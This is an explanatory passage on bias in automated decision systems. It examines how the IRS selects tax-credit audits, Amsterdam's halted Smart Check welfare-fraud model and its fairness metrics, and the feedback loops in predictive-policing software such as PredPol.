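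Cost is also a weaker argument for keeping the existing target among claimants of the credit. Elzayn and colleagues calculated that switching the target to total underpayment would raise the share of these audits involving substantial business income from 3% to 93% and make the audits nearly ten times as expensive. The extra tax detected would still far exceed the extra cost. But the IRS can't quickly turn people who process letters into business auditors, so at first it would probably have to audit fewer claimants.

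### What outsiders can know, and who decides

Black and colleagues didn't have the IRS's own models, so they could show what certain kinds of model would do, but not what the agency did. Elzayn and colleagues knew more, because the IRS told some members of the team how it selects returns, but the rules prevented them from publishing details that might help people avoid an audit. Their public case rests on official descriptions of the main selection program, which is meant to find people who don't qualify for credits, and on how closely their simulation matched the real audit rates. That is good evidence about the target, though readers can't check it against the actual system.

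Another objection, which seems right, is that a data scientist should not decide which tax offences the government pursues. The high audit rate for the credit dates from a 1997 deal in which the Clinton administration agreed to tougher enforcement and House Republicans agreed to preserve the credit's funding. An official may reasonably think that paying out public money by mistake is worse than failing to collect it, or that small errors would multiply if nobody checked them. Pressure to police credits continues. Cohn (2026), in *IRS improper payments on tax credits increased last year*, reports that the rate of improper payments on refundable tax breaks rose from 21.9% in 2024 to 26.5% in 2025.

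According to Elzayn and colleagues, Congress doesn't require the IRS to put overclaimed credits ahead of other unpaid tax, so the agency's leaders are free to change the priority. But they can weigh the consequences only if someone shows them. A data scientist who is told to find overclaimed credits can, with little extra work, use the data already in hand to train a second model on total underpayment and show the person in charge the audit rates from both models.

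### What the IRS changed

In September 2023, IRS commissioner Daniel Werfel wrote to Congress that internal work had validated the general findings and that the agency had begun to change how it chose returns claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit for audit. *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, reports that the division handling most of these cases started 183,607 audits of the credit in fiscal year 2023 and 86,521 the next year, a fall of 53%. Over the same period, the division more than doubled its other audits.

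Cutting audits reduces harm even if selection stays just as uneven. If the 2014 audit rates fell by 53% for everyone, they would be about 1.4% for Black claimants and 0.5% for others. The gap would shrink from roughly two percentage points to one, but Black claimants would still be almost three times as likely to be audited.

The IRS also introduced a new scoring model in 2024 and planned two machine-learning pilots. One was an alternative to the existing system for finding people who don't qualify for credits, an attempt to do largely the same task better. The other looks for questionable business expenses on returns claiming refundable credits, and tests the suggestion that larger business errors are a better target. It uses postal audits, so it might also show whether the IRS can check business returns more cheaply.

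The Treasury Department's *Letter from the Audit Disparities Fairness Tax Administration Subcommittee* (2024) describes progress in filling in parents' Social Security numbers missing from the data, and a trial that uses health-care tax forms for the same purpose. It also notes that some selection models are old and no longer pick the most productive cases.

TIGTA's main criticism was that the IRS had set no measurable goal for reducing the racial gap. The agency planned to wait until most of the audits had closed before estimating the race of the people selected, and it hadn't decided how to use the estimates. Congress's audit office, the GAO, had already urged the IRS in 2024 to consider more measures of performance when reviewing its automated selection. The IRS agreed to monitor the demographics of audit selection every year. Its managers also told TIGTA that they want to select people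 solely by their risk of noncompliance. That risk could mean either the chance of an error or its likely size, and the choice between them can change who is audited.

Since then the IRS has lost much of its capacity to audit. Its examination and collection staff fell by about 27% between fiscal years 2024 and 2025, according to The Fiscal Times' *IRS Audit Revenue Drops 35% Following Trump’s Staffing Cuts* (2026), and its division for small businesses and the self-employed started no new audits from March to September 2025. By January 2026, 17,517 of these staff remained, almost 10,000 fewer than in fiscal 2024, according to CBS News' *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds*. Revenue from audits fell from $10 billion to $6.5 billion. The Journal of Accountancy reported that the IRS opened 30% fewer audits of individuals and 27% fewer audits of people with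 incomes above $400,000.

Treasury officials told Reuters that enforcement revenue rose 12% in the first five months of fiscal 2026, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Tax enforcement weakened after Trump job cuts, IRS data shows*. But most enforcement revenue comes from collecting unpaid balances, so the increase is weak evidence about audits.

It is unclear whether the racial gap has narrowed. The income pattern seems to have persisted, since *IRS audits hit the richest — and the poorest* (Hood, 2026) reported that audits still focus overwhelmingly on those two groups. The staff cuts could make this worse, because complicated business returns need experienced auditors, and Black and colleagues' budget experiment suggests that an agency short of money will tend to choose cheap audits of the poor.

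Officials hope that AI will help a smaller workforce find better audit targets, but they haven't published a full plan, according to The Accountant. Cohn (2026) reported in September, in *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved*, that the IRS already uses AI for hundreds of purposes and hasn't assessed the risks of some of them. Any plan for selecting audits would need to specify what the new models should predict.

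## Amsterdam's welfare model: fairness considered from the start

The IRS began to change how it selects audits after outside researchers had measured the racial gap, whereas Amsterdam's welfare department set out to find such gaps before its model could affect anyone. In 2019 the department began designing Smart Check, a model to pick out welfare applications that deserved investigation. It tested the model for bias, consulted experts and welfare recipients, and gave the model's code to journalists who asked for it. It then tried the model on real applicants, could not show that the results were fair, and stopped the project in November 2023.

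Amsterdam knew what could go wrong. False fraud accusations in the childcare-benefit scandal affected nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, and led the Dutch government to resign in 2021. Amsterdam itself had used a "Fraud Scorecard" that treated education, neighbourhood, parenthood and gender as risk factors, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Public bodies responded to such cases with guidance. TU/e's *Algoritmes en Discriminatie* (2026) mentions a 2021 guide for the Interior Ministry and the City of Amsterdam's *The Fairness Handbook* (2022).

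When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and can refer suspicious cases to investigators. The investigators may request bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home, which can delay payment. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to Harry Bodaar, a policy adviser to the city and former fraud investigator. The city wanted its Smart Check model to take over the caseworker's first screening and flag fewer people, more accurately. According to one internal projection, it would keep up to 125 people out of debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

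Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) describes the aim as preventing the debts people incur when they receive too much assistance and have to repay it, rather than catching as many fraudsters as possible. But flagged applications still went to the enforcement department. An adviser who phoned applicants to correct their forms might have prevented many of the same debts.

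### Fifteen inputs and 3,400 old investigations

The final model used 15 facts about an applicant, such as earlier benefit claims, total assets and the number of addresses on file. The team left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postal codes, which can reveal a person's ethnic group.

The team chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that people can inspect. In its simplest form, it gives each input its own score, adds up the scores and converts the total into a risk between 0 and 1. Smart Check flagged anyone above 0.56, and an official could see how much someone's assets or addresses had contributed. That helps to catch a rule that makes no sense, but a sensible-looking rule can still burden one group more than others. If migrants have moved house more often, a score for the number of addresses will affect them more, and the formula won't show it.

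The training data came from about 3,400 past investigations, each labelled as "investigation-worthy" or not. The city admitted that this label was open to subjective interpretation. Lighthouse Reports found that more than half of the training cases were labelled investigation-worthy, while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice. Amsterdam's data covered people its staff had chosen to investigate, whereas the researchers who studied tax audits had random audits to learn from. Sennay Ghebreab, whose Civic AI Lab was among the groups the city says it consulted, warns that a model trained on such records can repeat old biases.

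The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project, but the Participation Council did not. The council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients, advocates and other members, first heard about Smart Check in autumn 2021, about two years after the design work began. The team reduced the number of inputs and dropped age in response to the council's comments. The council still asked the city to stop the project in March 2022, but the city continued.

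### Choosing a metric by what a mistake does to people

The city's handbook came out in May 2022, the month the team ran its first test. It recommends choosing a fairness metric by asking how a mistake would affect someone, and it borrows a decision tree from the Aequitas toolkit. The user first decides whether to compare groups by how many people the model selects or by how many mistakes it makes. If mistakes matter more, the user asks whether the labels are trustworthy, and then whether the intervention helps people or could hurt them. A fraud investigation can hurt people, so the tree leads to a metric based on false positives.

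The tree then leads to three metrics based on false positives. Amsterdam chose the false positive share, the proportion of all people in a group whom the model wrongly flags. Officials had considered how a needless investigation affects a person and wanted to spread that burden evenly. They rejected the false discovery rate because they thought it measured the efficiency of the predictions more than the overall effect on vulnerable groups.

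This choice was reasonable and practical. The city needed only the size of each group and the number of wrong flags, so it could calculate the same figure for its caseworkers without investigating the files they had not flagged. But the test compares error rates between groups without limiting how high they can be. A model that wrongly flags 20% of every group passes, while one that wrongly flags 3% of men and 4% of women fails.

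The city had more reason to hesitate over the labels. The handbook advises teams that don't trust their labels to look for other methods, such as checking whether a person's result would change if they belonged to a different group. It also says that most datasets have trustworthy labels, which is hard to reconcile with the city's admission about Smart Check. The team partly made up for this by having experts review again the applications that the model flagged in its first test.

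### The first test and its four verdicts

That test used applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and the experts' findings had no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports published the following results for the original model.

| Metric | Non-Dutch | Dutch | Non-Dutch figure divided by Dutch figure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Selection rate | 53.04% | 34.58% | 1.53 |
| False positive share | 17.68% | 13.70% | 1.29 |
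| False positive rate | 43.88% | 25.86% | 1.70 |
| False discovery rate | 33.33% | 39.60% | 0.84 |

By the city's chosen metric, non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged. Among only the applicants with clean files, the gap was 70%. Comparing selection rates would also make the model look harsher on non-Dutch applicants, but would not show how many of the extra flags were justified. Using the false discovery rate would make the model look harsher on Dutch applicants, because a flag on a Dutch applicant was more often wrong.

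These results are consistent because the false positive share equals the selection rate multiplied by the false discovery rate. For non-Dutch applicants, that is 53.04% × 33.33% = 17.68%. The model's flags were correct more often for non-Dutch applicants than for Dutch applicants, but it flagged so much more of the non-Dutch group that it also wrongly flagged a larger share of that group.

The model was also almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

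The team then ran the same test on its caseworkers, which few organisations do. The caseworkers were biased in the opposite direction and were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Without that comparison, the city might have assumed that the old process was neutral.

Dividing the false positive share in the table by the false positive rate gives the proportion of files with nothing to investigate, which is 40% for non-Dutch applicants and 53% for Dutch ones. So about 60% and 47% of the files had a positive label. Caseworkers flagged 7% of applications in practice, so the files were probably not typical applications.

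### Reweighting the training data

The team knew that the project would not survive unless it corrected the bias, so it reweighted the training data. Smart Check did not use nationality, but if non-Western applicants have more than their share of positive labels in the training data, the model will link characteristics common among them to risk.

Suppose there are 1,000 training files, 500 from each group, and that 300 of the non-Western files and 200 of the Western files have a positive label. The standard method has three steps:

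1. Work out how many files each combination of group and label would contain if the two were unrelated. Here the answer is 250 for all four combinations.
2. Divide that number by the actual number to get a weight. Positive non-Western files get 250/300, or 0.83, and negative ones get 250/200, or 1.25. Positive Western files get 1.25 and negative ones 0.83.
3. Train the model again, multiplying the penalty for an error on each file by the file's weight.

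The weight for group *g* and label *y* is P(*g*) × P(*y*) / P(*g*, *y*). Amsterdam's weights moved in the same directions as those in the example. Half of each group's total weight now belongs to positive files, so using facts common among non-Western applicants as warning signs improves the model's fit less.

By the city's metric, it worked. Western and non-Western applicants now had almost the same false positive share, and the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants largely closed. In internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers. Paul de Koning, the consultant who managed the pilot, saw this as a sign that the project could continue.

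But the team had corrected only for nationality. Men were as likely as before to be wrongly flagged, and the gap in false discovery rates grew substantially. Full-time parents already had a higher false positive rate than other applicants, and reweighting widened the difference. A spokesperson later explained that the city missed this because its bias analysis did not cover whether applicants had children.

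Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned officials that the reweighted model could still be unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain parts of the city. Checking every such combination soon becomes impractical, because each added characteristic leaves a smaller group of people.

Reweighting also removes a difference between groups without establishing where it came from. The weights might roughly cancel the error if investigators had been too quick to mark migrants' files as suspicious, but they would deprive the model of useful information if the difference was real. Hilde Weerts, a computer scientist who studied such methods for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, makes a similar criticism in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*. She says there are "a billion ways" to meet a constraint such as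 equal selection, and many may not serve its purpose.

### The live pilot

Published accounts disagree about when the pilot took place. The Pulitzer Center gives March 2023 as the planned start, and Lighthouse Reports gives June to August. Of the city's own documents, the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, a public description of the system, gives April to July, and the city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, gives April to August.

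More importantly, the sources disagree about whether caseworkers still screened applications independently of the model. According to the Pulitzer Center, a human reviewed the same applications as the model. Lighthouse Reports found that the model had fully replaced the old screening, so the city could no longer compare the two. The register supports Lighthouse Reports on the main point. Every application went through Smart Check. An enforcement employee then checked the flagged applications, while income-support staff handled the others and could refer them for investigation. The register entry describes no separate screening by caseworkers who hadn't seen the model's result.

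The model processed nearly 1,600 applications. The journalists found that investigations increased, although the model was meant to reduce them, and that it was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved a closer look. The bias had also changed direction, with the model now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones.

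openresearch.amsterdam gives a more favourable summary. It reports that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, but that the bias analysis was inconclusive. On performance, the journalists' version is more convincing because Lighthouse Reports worked from confusion matrices for the pilot. Even these have limits, since the city ran the calculations itself to protect applicants' privacy and could not exactly reproduce some of its earlier results. On bias, "inconclusive" may be the right word.

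Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, told the city council in late November 2023 that he was stopping the pilot. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* dates the end of the project to autumn 2024, but the council had already endorsed the decision at a meeting that April.

### Possible causes

The rise in investigations is the easiest part to explain. The model had learned from files in which positive labels were common, so a score of 0.56, the threshold for a flag, overstated the chance that something was wrong with a live application. Suppose half the training files were positive, 7% of live applications deserved investigation, and the files were otherwise alike. A score of 0.56 corresponds to odds of 0.56/0.44, or 1.27. Multiplying by the odds in the live population, 0.07/0.93, gives odds of 0.096, or a probability of about 9%. The threshold would have to be about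 0.93 to correspond to an even chance. Lighthouse Reports also concluded that the threshold was probably too low and that the city could easily have raised it.

The bias is harder to explain, and some of it may be chance. Suppose the applicants were 800 women and 800 men, and the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men. A 22% higher rate for women would be 18.3%, or 3.3 percentage points more. The 95% margin of error for that difference is about 3.7 points, so the true difference could be zero. If the model wrongly flagged a larger share of people, the same 22% relative difference would be stronger evidence of bias.

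The change from training files to live applications doesn't by itself explain the reversal by nationality. If reweighting had exactly equalised the false positive shares on files like those in the table, where 40% of the non-Dutch files and 53% of the Dutch ones were clean, the false positive rate would still have been about 1.3 times as high for non-Dutch applicants. In live applications, nearly all files are clean in both groups, so the false positive share is almost the same as the false positive rate. Non-Dutch applicants should therefore have been about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged, but the pilot found that Dutch applicants were wrongly flagged more often.

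Reweighting may have overcorrected for nationality. Overcorrection is a less obvious explanation for the change between men and women, but the result for parents shows that correcting for one group can affect others. The threshold could also have contributed, because lowering it adds people with middling scores, who may come disproportionately from one group.

The city could test the effect of the threshold with data it already has. Raising the threshold only removes flags, and staff have already checked the files that would remain flagged, so a data scientist could recalculate the gaps at 0.6, 0.7 and so on. Testing the effect of reweighting is harder. The city could run the original model on the pilot applications, but it would lack reliable outcomes for people whom only that model flagged.

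Subjective labels are the hardest cause to isolate because they affect both training and evaluation. In the pilot, enforcement staff decided which flags were wrong. If they were more lenient towards women than the experts in the first test had been, the model would appear to have become biased against women even if it hadn't changed. The pilot's bias was also in the same direction as the caseworkers' own, which may be a coincidence. To find out, the city would need several people to judge the same random sample of files without knowing the model's score or, as far as possible, the applicant's group.

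### Was the task itself the mistake?

The Participation Council's main objection applied regardless of these results. Its letter of March 2022 argued that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and that the algorithm was disproportionate, because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Even an unbiased model would have processed everyone's personal data to find those few. The council also objected that the city was using algorithms on its residents without enough transparency or democratic control.

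One reply is that caseworkers already screen every application and that many of the people they send to investigators have done nothing wrong, so a better screening method could spare some of them. The 3% also refers to fraud, whereas Smart Check looked for incorrect applications of any kind. But this reply works only if the model is better than the caseworkers. When De Zwart advised the city to stop in November 2023, his two main points were necessity and the model's unavoidable risk of automating unequal treatment.

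Several organisations share the council's doubts, though not all of them want a ban. Amnesty International (2023) considers it almost impossible in practice to build such systems without bias or discrimination. Bits of Freedom's *AVG Onderzoek* (2025) urges municipalities to consider whether they need an algorithm before they introduce one. Algorithm Audit, a Dutch non-profit, would allow the profiling of welfare recipients under strict conditions.

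De Koning and some of his colleagues wanted about 12 more months to test and refine the model. A larger sample could have settled some of the uncertainty. On the assumptions used above, a test would need about 2,000 men and 2,000 women to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between them, which would take about a year at the pilot's pace. But the model would wrongly flag more than 600 people in that time, and the sample would still be too small to learn much about migrant women or single fathers. The team could have reduced the harm by first raising the threshold and repeating the earlier test, in which flags had no consequences.

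Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, has a different concern about stopping the pilot. The city went back to a process that its own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, asks why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff, and notes that nobody tried systematically to correct the caseworkers' bias. Weeks before it ended the pilot, the city's executive had made a similar point in its reply to the city's audit office, *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2023), where it agreed that human bias is at least as hard to detect as bias in an algorithm.

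Stopping the model left the old bias in place. But the pilot gave the city no good evidence that Smart Check was fairer than its caseworkers, and it led to more people being investigated. To compare the two properly, the city would need to randomly assign applications to the model or a caseworker, then give all the flagged files to investigators who didn't know which had flagged them. Meanwhile, the city could act on what it has learned about its staff. It promised a report on human bias in the welfare process, but by June 2025 had postponed it several times.

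### What the city asked early and what it asked late

On balance, Smart Check is evidence for early ethics work. Because Amsterdam had chosen a metric, measured its caseworkers and planned a monitored trial, it could recognise a bad result after fewer than 1,600 applications. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its welfare model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, and France's social security agency had never audited its model for bias. Amsterdam's pilot still harmed people whom the model wrongly flagged, because they faced real checks, but the city stopped before the model became routine.

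The project's weakness was its choice of which questions to address early. The team worked on making the model fair for about two years before it asked the Participation Council for its view. City councillors learned of the project only in March 2023, when the pilot was about to start. One of them, Elisabeth IJmker, felt that the city was informing the city council instead of asking it to decide.

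The city also did not settle how much evidence of fairness would be enough. The handbook notes that no threshold for bias is widely accepted and tells teams to agree on one with the people concerned. In autumn 2023 the audit office recommended that the executive discuss with the council how certain it should be that an algorithm is free of bias. The executive planned that discussion for the first half of 2024. By then Groot Wassink had stopped Smart Check because the city could not rule out discrimination with certainty, a condition that neither a pilot of this size nor the caseworkers could have met.

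If councillors had debated that condition in 2019, they might have rejected the project, or accepted a less demanding standard and a longer trial. Either way, the city would have known what it was paying for. It estimates that it spent about €500,000 on Smart Check, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. IJmker recalls discussing with a colleague whether the money could have paid for more staff to make personal contact with residents. Weerts suggests that governments may do better to prevent fraud. De Zwart asks why the city doesn't build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but haven't applied. Such a model would raise some of the same privacy concerns, but a person flagged by mistake might only have to read an unnecessary letter.

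## Predictive policing: a deployed model that shapes its own data

Amsterdam ended its Smart Check pilot before anyone could retrain the model on the applications it had flagged. Police forces in the United States, however, have run crime-prediction software for years and fed it new records every day. Some of those records come from officers on patrol, and the software is used to decide where officers patrol. An early error can therefore affect the data collected later and, under some conditions, grow.

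The best-known product, PredPol, marks boxes of 500 by 500 feet on a map where it expects crime during a given shift. Its method comes from earthquake research, where one shock makes others nearby more likely. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, give the formula for the expected rate of incidents in area *r* at time *t*:

λᵣ(*t*) = μᵣ + Σ θω e^(−ω(*t* − *tᵢ*))

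Here μᵣ is the area's background rate, and the sum runs over earlier incidents there, which occurred at times *tᵢ*. Each incident temporarily raises the forecast. θ sets how strong this effect is, and ω sets how quickly it fades. The formula uses no information about the area's residents, but it also leaves out crimes that nobody recorded.

### Drug crime in Oakland

In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) asked what this algorithm would do with police records of drug crimes in Oakland, California. To judge the result, they needed an estimate of drug use that didn't come from the police. They built one from a 2011 national health survey that asks people about drug use and a synthetic population, a set of simulated residents with the same demographic make-up as the real city.

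By this estimate, drug use was spread fairly evenly across Oakland, but drug arrests were concentrated in two clusters of largely non-white, low-income neighbourhoods, which had about 200 times as many as the areas outside them. Lum and Isaac ran the algorithm for every day of 2011 and counted how often it would have sent police to each part of the city. It would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups' estimated rates of drug use were roughly equal.

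So far the algorithm only repeats the pattern in its data. Lum and Isaac then introduced a feedback loop. They assumed that police find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sends them, and added the extra incidents to the data for the following days. The gap between the forecasts for the targeted places and those for everywhere else kept growing.

The 20% is an assumption, so the simulation shows what would follow if extra patrols turned up extra crime, not how often they do. Critics also pointed out that people don't always take drugs at home. In HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum and Isaac replied that about 65% of the recorded incidents concerned possession, and that most drug use happens indoors, in homes or at social gatherings. The loop doesn't depend on that point, because even if the records were representative at the start, extra discoveries in the targeted places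 would soon skew them.

### Sixty red balls and forty black ones

Ensign and colleagues studied where such a loop leads, using a simple model with two areas and one officer. An urn holds one ball for each recorded incident, red for area A and black for area B. Each day the officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the area of that colour. A new ball of the same colour is added only when the officer discovers a crime there, because nobody else reports crimes in the model.

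Suppose the record starts with 60 incidents in A and 40 in B, but a patrol has the same 10% chance of finding a crime in either. The officer goes to A 60% of the time, so the next recorded incident has a 60% chance of coming from A. If it does, A's share of the record rises to 61/101, or 60.4%. If it comes from B, A's share falls to 60/101, or 59.4%. The average of the two, weighted by their chances, is

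0.6 × 60.4% + 0.4 × 59.4% = 60%.

The same holds after every later incident, so the expected share stays at 60%. In any single run, A's share drifts a little and then settles at a value drawn at random from a Beta(60, 40) distribution. About 95% of runs end with A receiving between 50% and 69% of patrols. If the record starts with only ten incidents, split 6 to 4, chance affects the outcome much more, and A ends up with less than half of patrols in about a quarter of runs. The officer does not learn in either case that the areas are alike. An officer who visited both equally often would learn this fairly soon, because after 1,000 more incidents the record would be about 560 to 540.

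Now suppose the chance of finding a crime is 10% in A and 11% in B. Ensign and colleagues define the ideal as patrolling each area in proportion to its crime, which gives B 52.4% of patrols. But when B's share reaches that figure, the next incident has a 54.8% chance of coming from B, because B has both more patrols and more crime per patrol. B's share therefore keeps rising past the ideal, and Ensign and colleagues prove that in the long run B receives all the patrols.

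This long-run outcome can take a very long time to arrive, though. Starting from 60 to 40, the urn on its average path needs about 7,000 recorded incidents before B gets half the patrols, about 19,000 before it gets its proper share, and more than 100 trillion before it gets 90%. For areas this similar, the theorem doesn't predict what would happen in any real city. The shift is faster when the areas differ more. It is also faster when old incidents drop out of the urn, because new ones then count for more. In simulations with Oakland's estimated rates of drug use (3.69 incidents a day in one area and 2.82 in another), where each ball had a 1% chance of being removed each day, the urn moved towards sending every patrol to the busier area within 1,000 days.

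The rule for sending out patrols also matters. PredPol marks the places with the highest forecasts, whereas in the urn model, even the quieter area gets some visits. If the officer always went to the area with more recorded incidents, A would get every patrol from the first day, even when B has more crime.

### Discounting what patrols find

The repair that Ensign and colleagues propose is short. When the officer finds a crime, draw a second ball, and record the crime only if the two balls have different colours. Then

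- chance of recording a crime in A = (A's share) × λ_A × (B's share)
- chance of recording a crime in B = (B's share) × λ_B × (A's share),

where λ_A and λ_B are the chances of finding a crime on a visit. The shares are the same in both lines, so new entries arrive in the ratio λ_A to λ_B, however lopsided the patrols. In practice, if police spend 90% of their time in one area, the system drops 90% of what they find there and 10% of what they find in the other. Survey statisticians do much the same when they give less weight to people whom they were more likely to sample, and weighting would avoid throwing records away.

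The filter works on the data without changing the software. Ensign and colleagues tested it on the PredPol algorithm in 300 simulated year-long runs. Without the filter, the share of patrols fluctuated wildly from run to run and missed the correct value, whereas the filtered share was still noisy but appeared to centre on it.

Crimes that residents report also hold the loop back, since people call the police whether or not a patrol is nearby. Let *x* be A's long-run share of patrols, *s* its true share of crime, and κ the combined weight of residents' reports from both areas divided by the weighted difference in what patrols discover. If B has more crime, then

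*x* = (1 + κ)/2 − √[((1 + κ)/2)² − *s*κ].

In the example with 10% and 11%, giving reports and discoveries equal weight makes κ = 21 and *s* = 0.476, so *x* is 46.4%, about one percentage point below the correct share. The table compares the rules for a record that starts at 60 to 40.

| How patrols and records work | A's final share if crime is equal (correct: 50%) | A's final share at 10% in A and 11% in B (correct: 47.6%) |
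| --- | --- | --- |
| Patrols always go to the area with more records | 100% | 100% |
| Patrols in proportion to records, discoveries only | 60% on average | 0% |
| The same, with residents' reports at equal weight | 50% | 46.4% |
| Discoveries only, with the discount | 50% | 47.6% |

A loop therefore amplifies an error when extra police attention produces a more than proportionate increase in new records, as under the first rule. It preserves the error when the two stay in proportion. The error fades when enough of the data doesn't depend on the model's predictions, or when someone corrects for where the police were looking. A real difference between areas can keep growing in the data even under a rule that would only preserve an error.

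All of this assumes that patrols and residents reveal crime at its true rate. If officers stop more people in one area, or residents there call the police more readily, estimates from the discounted record will also converge on the wrong crime rates. The repair also assumes that officers go where the software sends them.

### The company's answer, and what its forecasts looked like

PredPol's defence was that its data came from victims. Its chief executive, Brian MacDonald, told The Markup for *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021) that people usually report burglaries and car thefts to the police, and that the company advised clients not to predict drug offences or other crimes that depend on officers' discretion. Under the urn model, this is a good answer because it amounts to giving very little weight to crimes that police discover themselves.

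Four of the 38 agencies that The Markup studied had used PredPol to predict drug crime, and one of their police chiefs didn't recall being advised against it. Victims' reports are also skewed. According to the federal Bureau of Justice Statistics, people reported only 40% of violent crimes and under a third of property crimes in 2020, and white victims of violence report it less often than Black or Latino victims. A model that learns from such reports will underestimate crime in white neighbourhoods, even without a feedback loop.

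The Markup's reporters, working with Gizmodo, found 5.9 million PredPol forecasts on an unsecured server. The fewer white residents a neighbourhood had, the more likely the software was to predict crime there, and some neighbourhoods received more than 11,000 predictions while many whiter ones went years without any. MacDonald replied that the forecasts mirrored reported crime and directed police to the people most at risk of becoming victims. His reply deserves consideration, because burglary harms poor people too and a disparity in forecasts doesn't prove them wrong.

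The evidence doesn't prove a feedback loop, in which police activity changes the forecasts and the forecasts change police activity. There is some evidence for the first effect. In Elgin, Illinois, the deputy police chief said that arrests at a low-income housing complex, along with emergency calls, had fed the algorithm, which then issued 2,900 predictions for the complex in 29 months. But the same officer said police were there because of special programmes for the complex, not because of the software. In Plainfield, New Jersey, officials said they never used the predictions to direct patrols, in which case the predictions couldn't have shaped the data.

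In a 2018 paper, PredPol's founders acknowledged that forecasts could concentrate on places that already had police attention and so produce more arrests and more predictions there. They devised a version that spread predictions more evenly across groups but was somewhat less accurate. The company didn't adopt it, and MacDonald said it would have reduced protection for the neighbourhoods with the most victims. The maker of HunchLab, a rival product, did even out the number of predictions per neighbourhood because he worried about a vicious circle.

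### The Los Angeles trial

The best field evidence comes from *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018), which uses a randomised trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles police between November 2011 and January 2013. Every day, officers received a map with 20 boxes to patrol when they had time. The boxes came from the PredPol algorithm on randomly chosen days and from a police analyst on the others, and the officers didn't know which. The patrols were meant to prevent burglary, car theft and theft from cars.

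The table shows total arrests of Black, Latino and white people across the three divisions, with one division's counts scaled to equal numbers of days.

| | Analyst's maps | Algorithm's maps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Arrests in the three divisions | 5,470 | 5,325 |
| Black, Latino and white shares of these | 41%, 45%, 14% | 41%, 46%, 13% |
| Arrests inside the boxes | 169 | 326 |
| Reported crimes inside the boxes | 1,699 | 3,672 |
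| Arrests per 100 reported crimes in the boxes | 9.9 | 8.9 |

The algorithm made no detectable difference to who was arrested across whole divisions. Arrests roughly doubled inside the boxes, which Brantingham and colleagues attribute to the algorithm picking places with more crime. Arrests per crime were no higher, and were significantly lower in one division. The researchers also found no significant change in the ethnic mix of arrests inside the boxes.

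The division-wide result is fairly precise, but it is weak evidence about the software because only about 6% of arrests on the algorithm's days took place inside its boxes. In Southwest division, Black people accounted for 71 of 102 arrests (70%) in the analysts' boxes and 158 of 208 (76%) in the algorithm's. Because these counts are small, the 6-point difference has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, so the true effect could be zero or as much as 17 points.

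The trial also compared the algorithm with human analysts, who may have had biases of their own. Brantingham and colleagues say they can't tell whether the arrests themselves were biased, and that they had no data on stops and searches that ended without an arrest. The design is also poorly suited to detecting a feedback loop. Algorithm days and analyst days were mixed within the same divisions, so an incident recorded on an algorithm day would be in the files for both the analysts and the algorithm the next morning. Any slow build-up from a loop would therefore affect both arms of the trial.

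PredPol's founders ran this study, according to the AI Incident Database's copy of The Markup's methodology. That is a reason to want a replication, though the random assignment and published counts make the result hard to dismiss. The result also conflicts with the Oakland simulation less than it may seem to, because Lum and Isaac studied drug crime, which police mostly find by looking for it, while the trial studied burglary and car crime, which victims mostly report. Brantingham and colleagues write that "pessimism may be warranted" if a system turns to arrests or discretionary crimes.

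### Crime prediction in 2026

PredPol, renamed Geolitica in 2021, was due to close at the end of 2023. Its software had problems besides bias. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) checked 23,631 forecasts for Plainfield and found that fewer than 100 matched a reported crime of the right type. Most were bound to miss, because the software made about 80 predictions a day and the city never had more than 22 reported crimes in a day. Plainfield's Captain David Guarino thought the money spent on the software might have been better spent on a mentoring programme for young people.

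SoundThinking took on Geolitica's engineers and customers, but told The Markup that it hadn't bought the crime-prediction code. SoundThinking (2026) still lists ResourceRouter, its own product for directing patrols. Police forces that switch suppliers keep their old crime records, so the previous model may still affect the new one.

Computer Weekly reported that Amnesty International found at least 33 police forces in Britain had used predictive tools, 32 of them to forecast where crime would happen. Amnesty worried most about stop-and-search data, which is close to the worst case in the urn model because police produce all of it themselves. The UK government is paying for an AI crime map meant to cover England and Wales by 2030, with £4 million for prototypes due in April 2026. The choice of algorithm will matter less than whether the map learns mainly from victims' reports or from police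 activity.

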